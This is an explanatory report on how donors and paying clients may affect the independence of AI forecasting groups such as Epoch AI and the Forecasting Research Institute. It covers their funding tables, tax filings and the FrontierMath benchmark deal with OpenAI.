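# Whether earned revenue makes AI forecasting groups more or less independent than philanthropy

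## What does it mean for an AI forecasting group to be independent of its funders?

AI forecasting groups are research organisations that measure how fast artificial intelligence is improving and estimate what it will do next. Two of the best known are Epoch AI, a nonprofit that started in 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded. Governments, AI companies and journalists rely on their numbers. Both groups get most of their money from grants but also do research for paying clients, and observers disagree about which source of income threatens their independence more.

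Epoch AI publishes trend data. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Epoch AI also builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for AI systems, and keeps an index of overall AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) works mainly with people. Its *About FRI* describes panels of experts and skilled forecasters who predict AI progress and other long-term matters. It also describes conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an outcome would be if, say, a government adopted a particular policy.

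Hardly any readers can check an AI forecasting group's work. Reproducing an estimate of computing capacity takes data on chip shipments and some skill in estimating what companies don't disclose. Outsiders often can't see a benchmark's questions, because the benchmark loses its value once they leak into models' training data. And when a newspaper reports a 9% probability of some event in 2030, readers can't yet compare the forecast with the outcome. *What is Epoch?* (2025), an essay by Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla, gives the underlying reason, which is that a few people close to the technology have most of the information about AI, while everyone else gets only part of it, and late. Forecasting groups try to close that gap, but their readers have to take much of the work on trust.

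### Four things a payer can influence

A payer is any donor or client who gives a group money. Payers can influence what the group concludes, studies and publishes, and whether it survives. A group may be independent in some of these respects but not in others.

A conclusion effect is a change in what a study finds or says because of who pays for it. One possible case involves a panel of superforecasters (people whose past predictions proved unusually accurate) estimating how Covid-19 began. According to a report quoted in the wiki entry *Forecasting Research Institute*, the client sent the panel questions on 21 December and asked for reactions to several studies and articles. Over the next few days, the panel lowered its probability of a natural origin from 73% to 67%. It began to raise the estimate again after more work on genomic studies and on how often viruses cross from animals to people.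 A client who sends relevant evidence may be improving the forecast, but outsiders would find it hard to tell this from steering the forecast by sending evidence for only one side.

An agenda effect is a change in which questions a group studies. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* presents a database, commissioned by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, of 1,196 models. Epoch AI's reports on leading models usually focus on the computing power used to train them. This one gave much of its space to precautions against misuse, and found documented safeguards on only 3.2% of the models. The payment gives no reason to doubt that figure, and Epoch AI may well have thought the subject worthwhile anyway, but the money helped to put it ahead of other work.

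Funders' influence over what a group publishes is easy to miss, because the public never sees what the group holds back. In 2025 Epoch AI was considering whether to test AI companies' models before release, and worried that non-disclosure agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. The usual protection is editorial independence, a group's right to decide what its published work says without a payer's approval. Before taking on a partner, Epoch AI asks, among other things, whether it will have full editorial independence over "publishable outputs", according to *Funders*, its page listing donors and clients. Because that right covers only publishable outputs, it protects the wording of a published report but doesn't stop a client from keeping a report private. Epoch AI treats public release as a separate question and allows exceptions to it, for instance when it advises governments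 on sensitive topics.

Survival is the simplest of the four. TAI's *Leaving with Care* (2026) warns that when a funder leaves, grantees may lose staff, close programmes or shut down. Forecasting groups have particular cause for concern because much of their money comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to wherever it does most good. In 2026 a highly ranked forecaster addressed a post to that movement titled *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. Even a group whose grant agreement guarantees complete freedom for three years may worry about its funding in the fourth.

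### Kinds of money, and a line that blurs

Earned revenue is money paid for a service, such as a commissioned report, an evaluation or a consultation. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sells its most accurate forecasters' time, private sites for clients' own questions, and workshops. Philanthropic funding consists of grants and donations that support a group's work without entitling the giver to a service in return.

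A general support grant lets the recipient spend the money as it chooses, while a restricted grant must go to one project. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI progress forecasting panel* records a restricted grant for a panel of AI experts. (Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and is the main donor to both FRI and Epoch AI.) A grant's label does not always show how much freedom the recipient has. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* records another grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. Its heading is "General Support", but its stated purpose lists particular kinds of work, including research on how to forecast existential risks and how to spot early warning signs.

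Forecasting groups may also receive in-kind support, such as free access to a model or computing credits. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, allows the group to accept computing credits and requires it to disclose them in the research that used them. An account of a group's income can omit such support, even though a company can stop a study by withdrawing access to its model, just as a donor can by withdrawing a grant.

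Actual arrangements fit these definitions badly, as Sentinel Bio's funding of Epoch AI shows. Epoch AI lists Sentinel Bio among its donors, with $80,000 in September 2024 and $85,000 a year later, and lists clients separately under "Collaborations and consultations". In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov thanked Sentinel Bio for a grant and noted that Epoch AI owned the resulting dataset. But that same year Epoch AI gave its analysis of biological models for Sentinel Bio as an example of its paid service, in which it sent clients short private reports on their strategic questions and released the data publicly. The later database is described as "commissioned". Sentinel Bio therefore appears as a donor, a customer and a commissioner for one line of work. There is no sign that anyone meant to mislead. The arrangement resembled a gift because it produced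 a public dataset, but it also resembled a purchase because it included private advice.

FRI's main donor, Coefficient Giving, is also its client, because FRI has completed commissioned research to inform the donor's own grantmaking. Coefficient Giving has also bought forecasts from the company Hypermind. Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind* reproduces the donor's description of the $121,124 contract, which was for a tournament on AI development. In that description, the donor says it does not usually publish pages about contracts, so anyone who adds up a donor's published grants may miss some of what it has bought.

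### The two arguments

Supporters of earned revenue argue first that a group with one large donor depends on that donor to survive. The donor need not ask for changes to a report, because researchers who want the next grant can work out which findings would be unwelcome. A group with thirty clients can lose any one of them and carry on, so it can risk giving each of them bad news. Clients also have a reason to want accurate forecasts, because an investor or electricity company that plans around a wrong one loses money, whereas a donor may be paying for a cause. Donors' preferences also affect which work gets funded. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* records a practitioner's complaint about having to fight for renewed funding while tens of millions went into more research and more platforms. Donors' money may also be tied to the AI industry. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the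 AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of philanthropy for AI safety depended on the stock-market listings of AI companies. Profit from client work belongs to the group itself. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, and puts the profit mainly into public research.

The opposing case is that selling forecasts makes a group less independent than general-support donations do. A donor who gives general support has no claim on the product, but a client judges whether it was worth the price before buying again, so a group that relies on repeat business learns what its customers like to hear. It can please them without falsifying anything, by choosing a convenient definition or softening a summary. The customers with the most money and the strongest interest in AI forecasts are AI companies and their investors, who may well want the same answer. If they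 do, they form a payer bloc, which influences a group as a single payer would, however many clients the group has. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes this danger for organisations that test AI systems, many of which are small and so can easily come to depend on the companies whose products they assess. Even scrupulous client work takes staff away from questions that matter to the public but to no particular buyer, and the public learns nothing from reports that clients keep private.

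### Being independent and looking independent

Both arguments concern what payers do to research, but what readers believe payers do also matters. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that nobody can measure independence in absolute terms, and that it depends on whether a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free from undue influence. His test, taken from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust its assessment materially less if it published every detail of a conflict of interest. To illustrate this, he asks readers to imagine oil companies in place of AI companies, with a charity standing between them and the group that judges them.

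This test of whether a group appears independent is hard to improve on, but it cannot show whether the group is independent in fact. A group might shade its findings to suit a donor whom any reasonable reader would think harmless, and another might report honestly on a company that pays it. To be credible, a group needs both kinds of independence. Readers doubt even sound work when the group behind it doesn't appear independent. Epoch AI conceded that OpenAI's special access to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had commissioned, "diminished confidence" in the scores of OpenAI's models, and it did so whether or not any score was wrong. If a group only appears independent, readers trust figures that they ought to doubt, and this can go on longer when the group is more reputable.

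Institutions that deal with such conflicts tend to address both actual and apparent ones. RAND, a large American research organisation, promises to avoid "both the appearance and reality" of conflicts of interest. This promise appears at the front of its study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Transluce likewise aims to disclose relationships that could affect its findings or appear to. In 2025 it received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations and none from the companies themselves. By the definitions above, this is the freest kind of philanthropic funding, but a reader of Transluce's work on either company would still want to know about it. Even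 regulators haven't settled how much independence to demand. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to advise on what independence should require of outside evaluators of the most capable general-purpose models.

### Why forecasting is a special case

A forecaster who flatters an AI company with predictions about the 2040s may have retired by the time anyone can tell, whereas a pollster who flatters a candidate before an election is found out within weeks. *Save 2050* (2026), a design for a very long-range prediction platform, describes this as an incentive problem, since a reward that forecasters must wait until 2050 to receive is worth close to nothing to them today. A prediction market alone does not solve this, because until the date arrives there is no known outcome to pull the price back towards the truth, and noise and sentiment may move it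 instead.

The same reasoning applies to the temptation to please a payer. Suppose that shading a forecast brings a group a gain G now, and that exposure after T years would cost it a loss L. If the probability of exposure is p and the group discounts the future at a yearly rate r, shading pays whenever

G > pL / (1 + r)^T.

At a discount rate of 10%, and assuming that exposure is certain, a loss only 1.1 times the gain is enough to deter a group from shading a forecast that resolves next year. For a forecast that resolves in 2050, 24 years off, the loss has to be nearly ten times the gain. Few researchers are this calculating, and many would report honestly with no penalty, but the formula shows how much less the risk of exposure deters a group inclined to please its funders when the forecast resolves decades later.

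A slant in a group's forecasts may also well go undetected. If a group gives an event a 20% chance and the event happens, that doesn't refute the forecast. Only a long run of resolved forecasts can reveal a slant, and Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks one. They also show that estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Even different framings of the same definition can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years. A funder who prefers an early or late date could therefore get it by influencing the question, even if the forecasters answered honestly.

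Anyone can score a short-range forecast once its date has passed, but Project Hindsight's *Metaforecasting* quotes a 2015 complaint by Tetlock and Dan Gardner that people seldom check forecasts afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute has checked some of its own. In 2022 it asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025. Some of the misses were large. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

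The next batch of those questions resolves in 2030, and many of the rest concern dates as late as 2100. So far, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks, so a forecaster's good record on 2025 is very little help in deciding whether to trust their forecasts for 2100. FRI is working on ways to reward truthful long-range forecasts.

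## Who pays for Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and similar groups?

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of both Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Epoch AI also has more than a dozen paying clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It doesn't publish what they pay, but by a rough estimate their fees were up to a fifth of the money it raised in 2024 and 2025. FRI reported no income from services in its first three tax years.

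### Epoch AI's donors

Epoch AI lists the donations of $70,000 or more that it has received since 2022. The stated amounts total just over $50 million.

| Donor | Total | Share | Dates | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% | June 2022 to October 2026 | Mostly general support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% | May and October 2026 | General support |
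| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% | January 2025 | General support |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% | January 2025 | General support |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% | January 2025 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% | September 2024 and 2025 | Tracking biological AI models |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% | December 2025 | Robotics research |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% | March 2023 | General support |
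| Schmidt Sciences | Not stated | – | December 2025 | Pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems |
| **Total** | **$50,056,707** | **100%** | | |

Coefficient Giving has been the main funder on this list from the beginning. In the report on its first year, Epoch AI, then called Epoch, said it had 13 staff and had received $1.96 million in a single grant from Coefficient Giving.

The largest and most recent grant to Epoch AI was $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That is nearly half of what Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI to date and about four and a half times what Epoch AI spent in 2025. Epoch AI doesn't state how many years the grant covers, and most of it is presumably still unspent. Without that grant, Coefficient Giving's share of the listed donations would be 92%.

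Epoch AI labels about 93% of the money it receives from Coefficient Giving as general support. The exceptions are $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 for computing, and $70,000 for improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark. So Epoch AI has wide discretion over how it spends this money, but depends on one donor for nearly all of it.

The smaller donors are less separate than they appear in the table. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is also the main source of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away, so those two rows are nearly one donor. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded an investment fund focused on AI. He donated his $200,000, but he has the same sort of commercial interest in the subject as the investors who hire Epoch AI.

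The list leaves out gifts under $70,000, the size of the Schmidt Sciences grant, and everything that clients pay.

### Epoch AI's clients

Epoch AI names its clients and describes the work in a few words, though it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

| Type | Client | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | OpenAI | FrontierMath (2024–25); an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems (2026) |
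| | Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024–25); model evaluations (2025); testing its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
| | xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| | Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| | Blitzy | Software engineering evaluations (2025) |
| Governments | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations (2024–25) |
| | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (UK) | Short analysis of successive generations of AI chips (2025) |
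| | EU AI Office | Technical consultations (2026) |
| Investors | Bridgewater Associates AIA Labs | Consultations (2025–26) |
| | Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on the scaling of reinforcement learning (2025) |
| Nonprofits and universities | EPRI, a research body for the electricity industry | Joint report on energy demand for AI training (2024–25) |
| | METR | Software engineering benchmark (2025) |
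| | AI Index, at Stanford University | Joint report on the cost of AI development, and a study of AI applications (2024–25) |

Nine of the 17 engagements on Epoch AI's list are for AI companies, six of them for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One of the nonprofit clients is METR, which refuses payment from AI companies for its own evaluations.

AI companies probably account for a larger share of Epoch AI's fees than of its engagements. Epoch AI enlisted more than 70 mathematicians to write hundreds of original problems for FrontierMath, according to its *Work with our experts*. That must have cost far more than advising a government department or writing one short analysis of chips. Epoch AI doesn't publish its fees, so outsiders can't check this.

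Epoch AI (2026) listed 13 commissioned research projects and consultations in its review of 2025. Three AI companies commissioned five of them. OpenAI paid for Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level problems. xAI paid for an assessment of the mathematical abilities of its model Grok 4. Google DeepMind commissioned a similar assessment of Gemini Deep Think, the report *AI in 2030*, which projects current trends to the end of the decade, and a co-authored paper on combining the results of different benchmarks. Public bodies commissioned three of the other projects, investors two, and nonprofits and universities three.

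Epoch AI's two lists differ slightly. The funding page includes a 2025 job for Blitzy that the annual review omits, and it dates the EU AI Office's consultations to 2026, while the review counts them in 2025. A reader who wants a complete list of clients has to consult both documents.

Epoch AI also sells investors and governments a retainer, which includes answers to their queries within 24 hours and forecasts of the AI market. In its description of the service, it lists the EU AI Office, Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater as current or former clients. A retainer provides steadier income than a single report, but clients can decide not to renew it.

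Donors and clients sometimes pay for the same project. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, and Coefficient Giving later paid for improvements to it. Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, and OpenAI then paid for work on its verifier, which checks whether a proposed solution is right. Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch AI's research much as a client would. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its work on AI governance and policy, told Epoch AI that its reports often supplied estimates for an analysis of AI timelines, on which Coefficient Giving's grantmaking strategy partly depends.

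### How much do the clients pay?

Epoch AI raised $10.3 million "from donors and collaborators" in 2025. The collaborators include paying clients, but Epoch AI didn't publish the split. Subtracting the listed donations from the total gives an estimate of the clients' share. Epoch AI also reported that the 2025 total was 40% higher than the year before, which means it raised about $7.4 million in 2024. The clients' share for that year can be estimated the same way.

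| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | about $7.4 million | $10.3 million | about $17.7 million |
| Listed donations | $4.2 million | $10.0 million | $14.2 million |
| Remainder | about $3.1 million | about $0.3 million | about $3.5 million |
| Remainder as a share of money raised | 43% | 3% | 20% |

The figure for 2025 alone can't be an accurate estimate of client income. The remainder of about $345,000, divided among 13 commissions, is roughly $26,500 each, and Epoch AI may leave engagements worth less than $30,000 off its list. A group that aims to charge as much as industry consultants is unlikely to have earned so little from work that included a research-level mathematics benchmark.

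Timing probably explains much of the gap between the two years. OpenAI may have paid for most of its benchmark in 2024. Three donors gave a total of $1.2 million in January 2025, and if they had promised it in December, Epoch AI may have counted it as money raised in 2024. Moving it to 2024 would leave remainders of about $1.9 million and $1.5 million. The combined remainder is $3.5 million either way, so it is the better guide.

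The 20% figure is only a rough guess. The remainder includes small donations and perhaps the Schmidt Sciences grant, so fees may have been lower. Epoch AI may also count grants in instalments. Fees were lower still if part of the $6.9 million that Coefficient Giving awarded in April 2023 counted towards 2024, but higher if only part of the $8.5 million it awarded in April 2025 counted towards 2025. The listed donations also include Sentinel Bio's payments, which Epoch AI has elsewhere described as client work.

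Coefficient Giving's grants in 2024 and 2025 made up about 72% of all the money Epoch AI raised in those years, which makes it the one payer Epoch AI could not easily lose. Its share of listed donations is higher, at 96%, but that figure leaves out clients and includes a very large grant that arrived only this October.

American nonprofits must report income from services separately from gifts in their tax filings, so the filings should show exactly how much each group earns. Siviq republishes these filings, and its *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* has only one return for Epoch AI, covering 2024. It shows revenue of $180,010, of which $100,000 came from services and $80,010 from gifts. Taken at face value, that would mean Epoch AI earned more than half its income.

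But the return covers almost none of what Epoch AI did that year. Until early 2025 the group operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages money for a project without its own charitable status. Coefficient Giving's $4.1 million grant of April 2024 does not appear in the return, so it presumably went through the sponsor. The gifts the return does list total within $10 of the $80,000 that Sentinel Bio donated in September 2024.

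On its return, a nonprofit of this type must report how far its receipts from each customer exceed $5,000, so that the share of its support coming from the wider public can be worked out. Epoch AI reported an excess of $95,000 on service receipts of $100,000, which is possible only if a single customer paid the whole amount. Client income can therefore be as concentrated as grants, at least in a start-up year.

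Epoch AI's tax return for 2025, the year it left its sponsor, should cover far more of its work. Until it is available, the share of Epoch AI's income that comes from clients isn't public.

### The Forecasting Research Institute

Coefficient Giving made all its published grants to FRI under its old name, Open Philanthropy, and the records of them come to $17.8 million.

| Purpose | Amount | Period or date |
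|---|---|---|
| A forecasting platform and research on techniques | $6,305,675 | Three years from December 2022 |
| Panel of AI experts | $1,071,000 | Two years, probably from 2024 |
| General support | $10,080,000 | Three years from February 2025 |
| Project with forecasters who disagree about AI risk | $150,000 | – |
| Benchmark of language models' forecasting | $100,000 | – |
| Prize for a report on its 2022 tournament on existential risk | $75,000 | – |
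| Analysis of accuracy in past forecasting competitions | $60,000 | – |

According to Open Philanthropy, the first of these grants followed its October 2021 support for planning work by Tetlock, so its backing predates FRI. Good Ventures also records the $10.08 million award, and another Open Philanthropy page lists three of the smaller grants. FRI's accounts show that other organisations owed it $535,500 in grants at the end of 2024. This is exactly half of the $1,071,000 that Open Philanthropy awarded for the panel, which suggests that the panel grant had been made by then.

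FRI's tax filings show much less regular funding. The figures below come from Grantable, Intellispect and Siviq, three websites that republish American tax returns.

| Year | Gifts and grants | Income from services | Total revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5,352,800 | $0 | $5,352,800 | $320 |
| 2023 | $225,000 | $0 | $235,026 | $1,435,017 |
| 2024 | $3,014,850 | $0 | $3,099,314 | $2,293,916 |

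In 2023 FRI was spending money that it had already recorded as income in 2022, so the 2023 return alone could wrongly suggest that its donors had abandoned it. Under FRI's accounting method, a nonprofit can record most of a three-year grant in the year a donor promises it, so awards and yearly receipts don't match. Dividing one year's grant by that year's revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much FRI depends on Open Philanthropy. The $10.08 million award came too late to appear in any of these returns.

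FRI recorded $8.6 million in gifts and grants from 2022 to 2024. Open Philanthropy's published awards, other than the $10.08 million, account for at most about $7.8 million of that, assuming all the undated ones fell within those years. If the published records are complete, other donors gave at least $800,000, or nearly a tenth of the total. Open Philanthropy's share grows from 2025, since its new award alone is larger than everything FRI had received from all donors up to then.

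*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the first results from FRI's monthly survey of 339 experts. It credits Open Philanthropy and an individual, Craig Falls, with funding the research, but doesn't state how much each gave.

Donors have also attached more conditions to FRI's money. At the end of 2023 it held no funds with donor restrictions, but a year later restricted funds made up $2.7 million of its $5 million in net assets. FRI therefore could not freely redirect about half of its net assets. Such restrictions may only limit when a group can spend the money, so the increase doesn't show that donors chose more of FRI's topics.

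FRI publishes little about its clients. Its profile on the Effective Altruism Forum mentions work with policymakers and nonprofit organisations but doesn't name them. Its tax returns show no service income in any of the three years, even though it has completed commissioned research for Coefficient Giving. FRI may have done that work after 2024, or it may have recorded the payment as a grant. If it recorded the payment as a grant, its service income figures leave out some commissioned research. Based on the public record, FRI is funded almost entirely by philanthropy, while Epoch AI has both a dominant donor and a sizeable consulting business.

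### Metaculus and Transluce

Metaculus has gone further into selling forecasts than Epoch AI or FRI. Clients who hire its forecasters can have their questions put on its public platform, which has hosted more than 24,600 questions, so a paid question may appear among thousands of unpaid ones. Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a kind of company with a stated social purpose, so it doesn't file the public tax return that Epoch AI and FRI must, and it has less obligation than they do to disclose how much it earns from clients.

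Transluce, unlike the others, publishes how much of its revenue comes from employees of particular AI companies. Epoch AI names its larger individual donors but not their employers. A reader can look up a well-known name like Aschenbrenner's, but would struggle to work out what share of Epoch AI's smaller donations comes from employees of the companies it measures.

### How much the groups disclose

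Most of what the public knows about Epoch AI's funding comes from Epoch AI itself. No law requires it to publish a list of clients, but it has promised to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. It also keeps its funding page current, and added the October 2026 grants within two months. The main thing the page leaves out is how much clients pay in fees. Epoch AI could publish one total for all clients, or one for each type of client, without revealing the price of any contract.

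Information about the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) funding comes mainly from its donor and from tax filings, which appear long after the money arrives. In September 2026, the FRI website menu shown on its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* had no entry for funders or clients. Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, gives FRI full marks for its financial statements and audit committee, but zero on whether it discloses its tax form on its own website. FRI provides its financial statements and conflict of interest policy on request.

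FRI's approach would be a bigger problem if it had many clients. Nearly all its money comes from one foundation that publishes its grants, so an outsider can reconstruct its income fairly well. Clients usually don't publish what they buy, so if FRI began to sell research on Epoch AI's scale, readers would depend on FRI to tell them who was paying.

### Shares in AI companies

Epoch AI also has a financial interest in AI through its own investments. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within what it describes as a diversified portfolio. It reasons that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. If AI advances quickly, both the value of the shares and demand for reliable information about AI should rise.

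This is a sensible hedge for a research group, but Epoch AI's wealth now depends partly on the trends it forecasts. Epoch AI estimates chip sales, tracks the construction of data centres and sells market forecasts to investors. One of its reports is unlikely to move a large chipmaker's share price, so distorting one would bring little profit. A more realistic concern is that staff might trade the group's holdings on unpublished findings, or become a little slow to question a boom that funds their work. No evidence suggests that either has happened.

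Epoch AI deserves some credit for disclosing the investments, but it doesn't state on its funding page how much it has invested, in which companies, or whether it restricts trading before a publication. The portfolio could easily include Alphabet, which owns Epoch AI's client Google DeepMind. It could also be large, since Epoch AI raised about $5 million more than it spent in 2025. FRI held $3.3 million in publicly traded securities at the end of 2024, about two-thirds of its assets, and it doesn't identify them in its tax return either. They may be government bonds or funds with no particular connection to AI.

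Under METR's reasonable-outsider test, the size of the holding matters. Most readers would probably be unconcerned if AI stocks made up 2% of Epoch AI's reserves, but more would worry at 40%.

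## What happened when AI companies paid Epoch AI for work?

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and their contract kept the payment secret until OpenAI was about to announce a record score on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know whom they were working for. OpenAI also got problems and answers that only it can use. But nobody has shown that a published score was false. Epoch AI has been far more open about its work for AI companies since then, and has published several findings that those companies can't have liked.

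### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI wanted hundreds of hard problems that no AI model could have been trained on, so it had to pay professional mathematicians to write them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several potential funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. The statement doesn't name the other potential funders or explain why none of them paid for the work, so it's unclear whether a charitable donor could have funded it instead.

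OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else. Epoch AI had editorial independence in the usual sense, because OpenAI could not veto the scores. But it had agreed to get OpenAI's permission before telling the public that OpenAI was involved and paying for the work.

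Epoch AI asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but didn't get it in time, and the first four versions of its paper didn't acknowledge OpenAI's support. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI had given permission shortly before the announcement, and The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI added a footnote thanking OpenAI the same day. The client therefore decided when readers would learn of its role, and for the benchmark's first six weeks they had no reason to suspect that an AI company owned it.

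In January 2025, one of Epoch AI's contractors complained on the forum LessWrong that nobody had told the more than 60 contributing mathematicians about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented the group from disclosing the funding earlier (Fortune, 2025).

The contract explains only some of what Epoch AI didn't disclose. Epoch AI says it was always free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them never heard this. When OpenAI let Epoch AI disclose the partnership in December, Epoch AI didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers. Readers learned that a month later, after the complaint. Epoch AI was responsible for these omissions, whether it was careless or worried that the truth would make recruiting harder. Had they known, some mathematicians might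 have refused to write problems for an AI company, or charged it more than they charged a nonprofit.

### What OpenAI could see

Under the original arrangement, OpenAI was to receive the problems and solutions for most of the benchmark, but only the problems for a final set of 50. Epoch AI would use those 50, called the holdout set, to check OpenAI's scores. If a company has trained a model on the solutions it holds, the model should do much better on those problems than on equally hard ones whose solutions the company has never had.

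Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout set in January 2025, so when OpenAI announced its 25.2%, Epoch AI had no holdout result to compare it with. Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that a separate set already protected the benchmark. But according to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said that he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on a holdout set it was still developing.

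Until then, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. This reassured few of the critics. A verbal promise is hard to enforce, and outsiders can't examine its wording. A written one would have been better, but only OpenAI knows what goes into its training data, and a company can train on leaked test material without noticing.

The promise also covered only training. A company that holds a test and its answers can run the test on every trial version of a model and keep whichever versions do best. This uses the problems to build the model, even though they never enter the training data. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all, but outsiders could not check that either.

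Picking the best version could not have produced o3's result by itself. On 300 problems, luck typically moves the score of a model whose true level is 25% by about 2.5 percentage points. The best of ten equally good versions would score roughly four points too high, far less than the gap between 2% and 25%. Repeated use of the test over months of development could raise the score more, because each round of choices builds on the previous one.

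Epoch AI later added a research-level Tier 4 to the benchmark, and now calls the original, easier set Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives an exact count of what OpenAI held in early 2026. The table leaves out twelve public problems.

| | Private problems | Problems OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 (18%) |
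| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 (42%) |

The Tier 4 holdout is stronger than the one for Tiers 1–3 because Epoch AI withholds the problems as well as the answers. OpenAI has every problem in Tiers 1–3, so it could hire mathematicians to work out the missing answers.

No other AI company has any of this material. OpenAI can test its own models on most of FrontierMath at any time, while Google and Anthropic must wait for Epoch AI to test theirs. This gives OpenAI a commercial advantage even if it has reported every score honestly.

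### Was the o3 score false?

In April 2025 Epoch AI published its own test of o3. The model scored about 10%, compared with 25% in OpenAI's December test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* gives two innocent explanations for the difference. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model, and Epoch AI had since changed the set of problems. Either could matter a good deal, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating, but it doesn't confirm the 25% either. The December figure will probably never be verified, because outsiders could test only the version that OpenAI released.

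Epoch AI has better evidence on later models because it had holdout sets by then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro had solved eight of the 48 private problems in at least one of two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 55% of the unseen Tier 4 problems and 25% of those OpenAI had access to. If OpenAI had trained on the Tier 4 answers, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had access to.

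On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems OpenAI had solutions to and 42% on the 53 held-out problems. Epoch AI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant, but a holdout set of that size is too small to detect anything but a large effect. Those scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +25 points for the difference, which is consistent with either no advantage or a large one. Even if Epoch AI had withheld half of the 290 solutions, a 10-point gap would not have been significant.

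The case against Epoch AI and OpenAI rests on concealment and unequal access, both of which Epoch AI has admitted. The holdout results are weak evidence that the scores are sound, and nothing published so far shows that they aren't. Someone who only checked Epoch AI's numbers for errors would have found nothing to object to in the original deal.

### What Epoch AI promised, and what it did next

In its January 2025 statement, Epoch AI promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose such agreements publicly without being asked. It didn't promise to keep ownership of its benchmarks or treat AI companies equally until a year later, with a different project.

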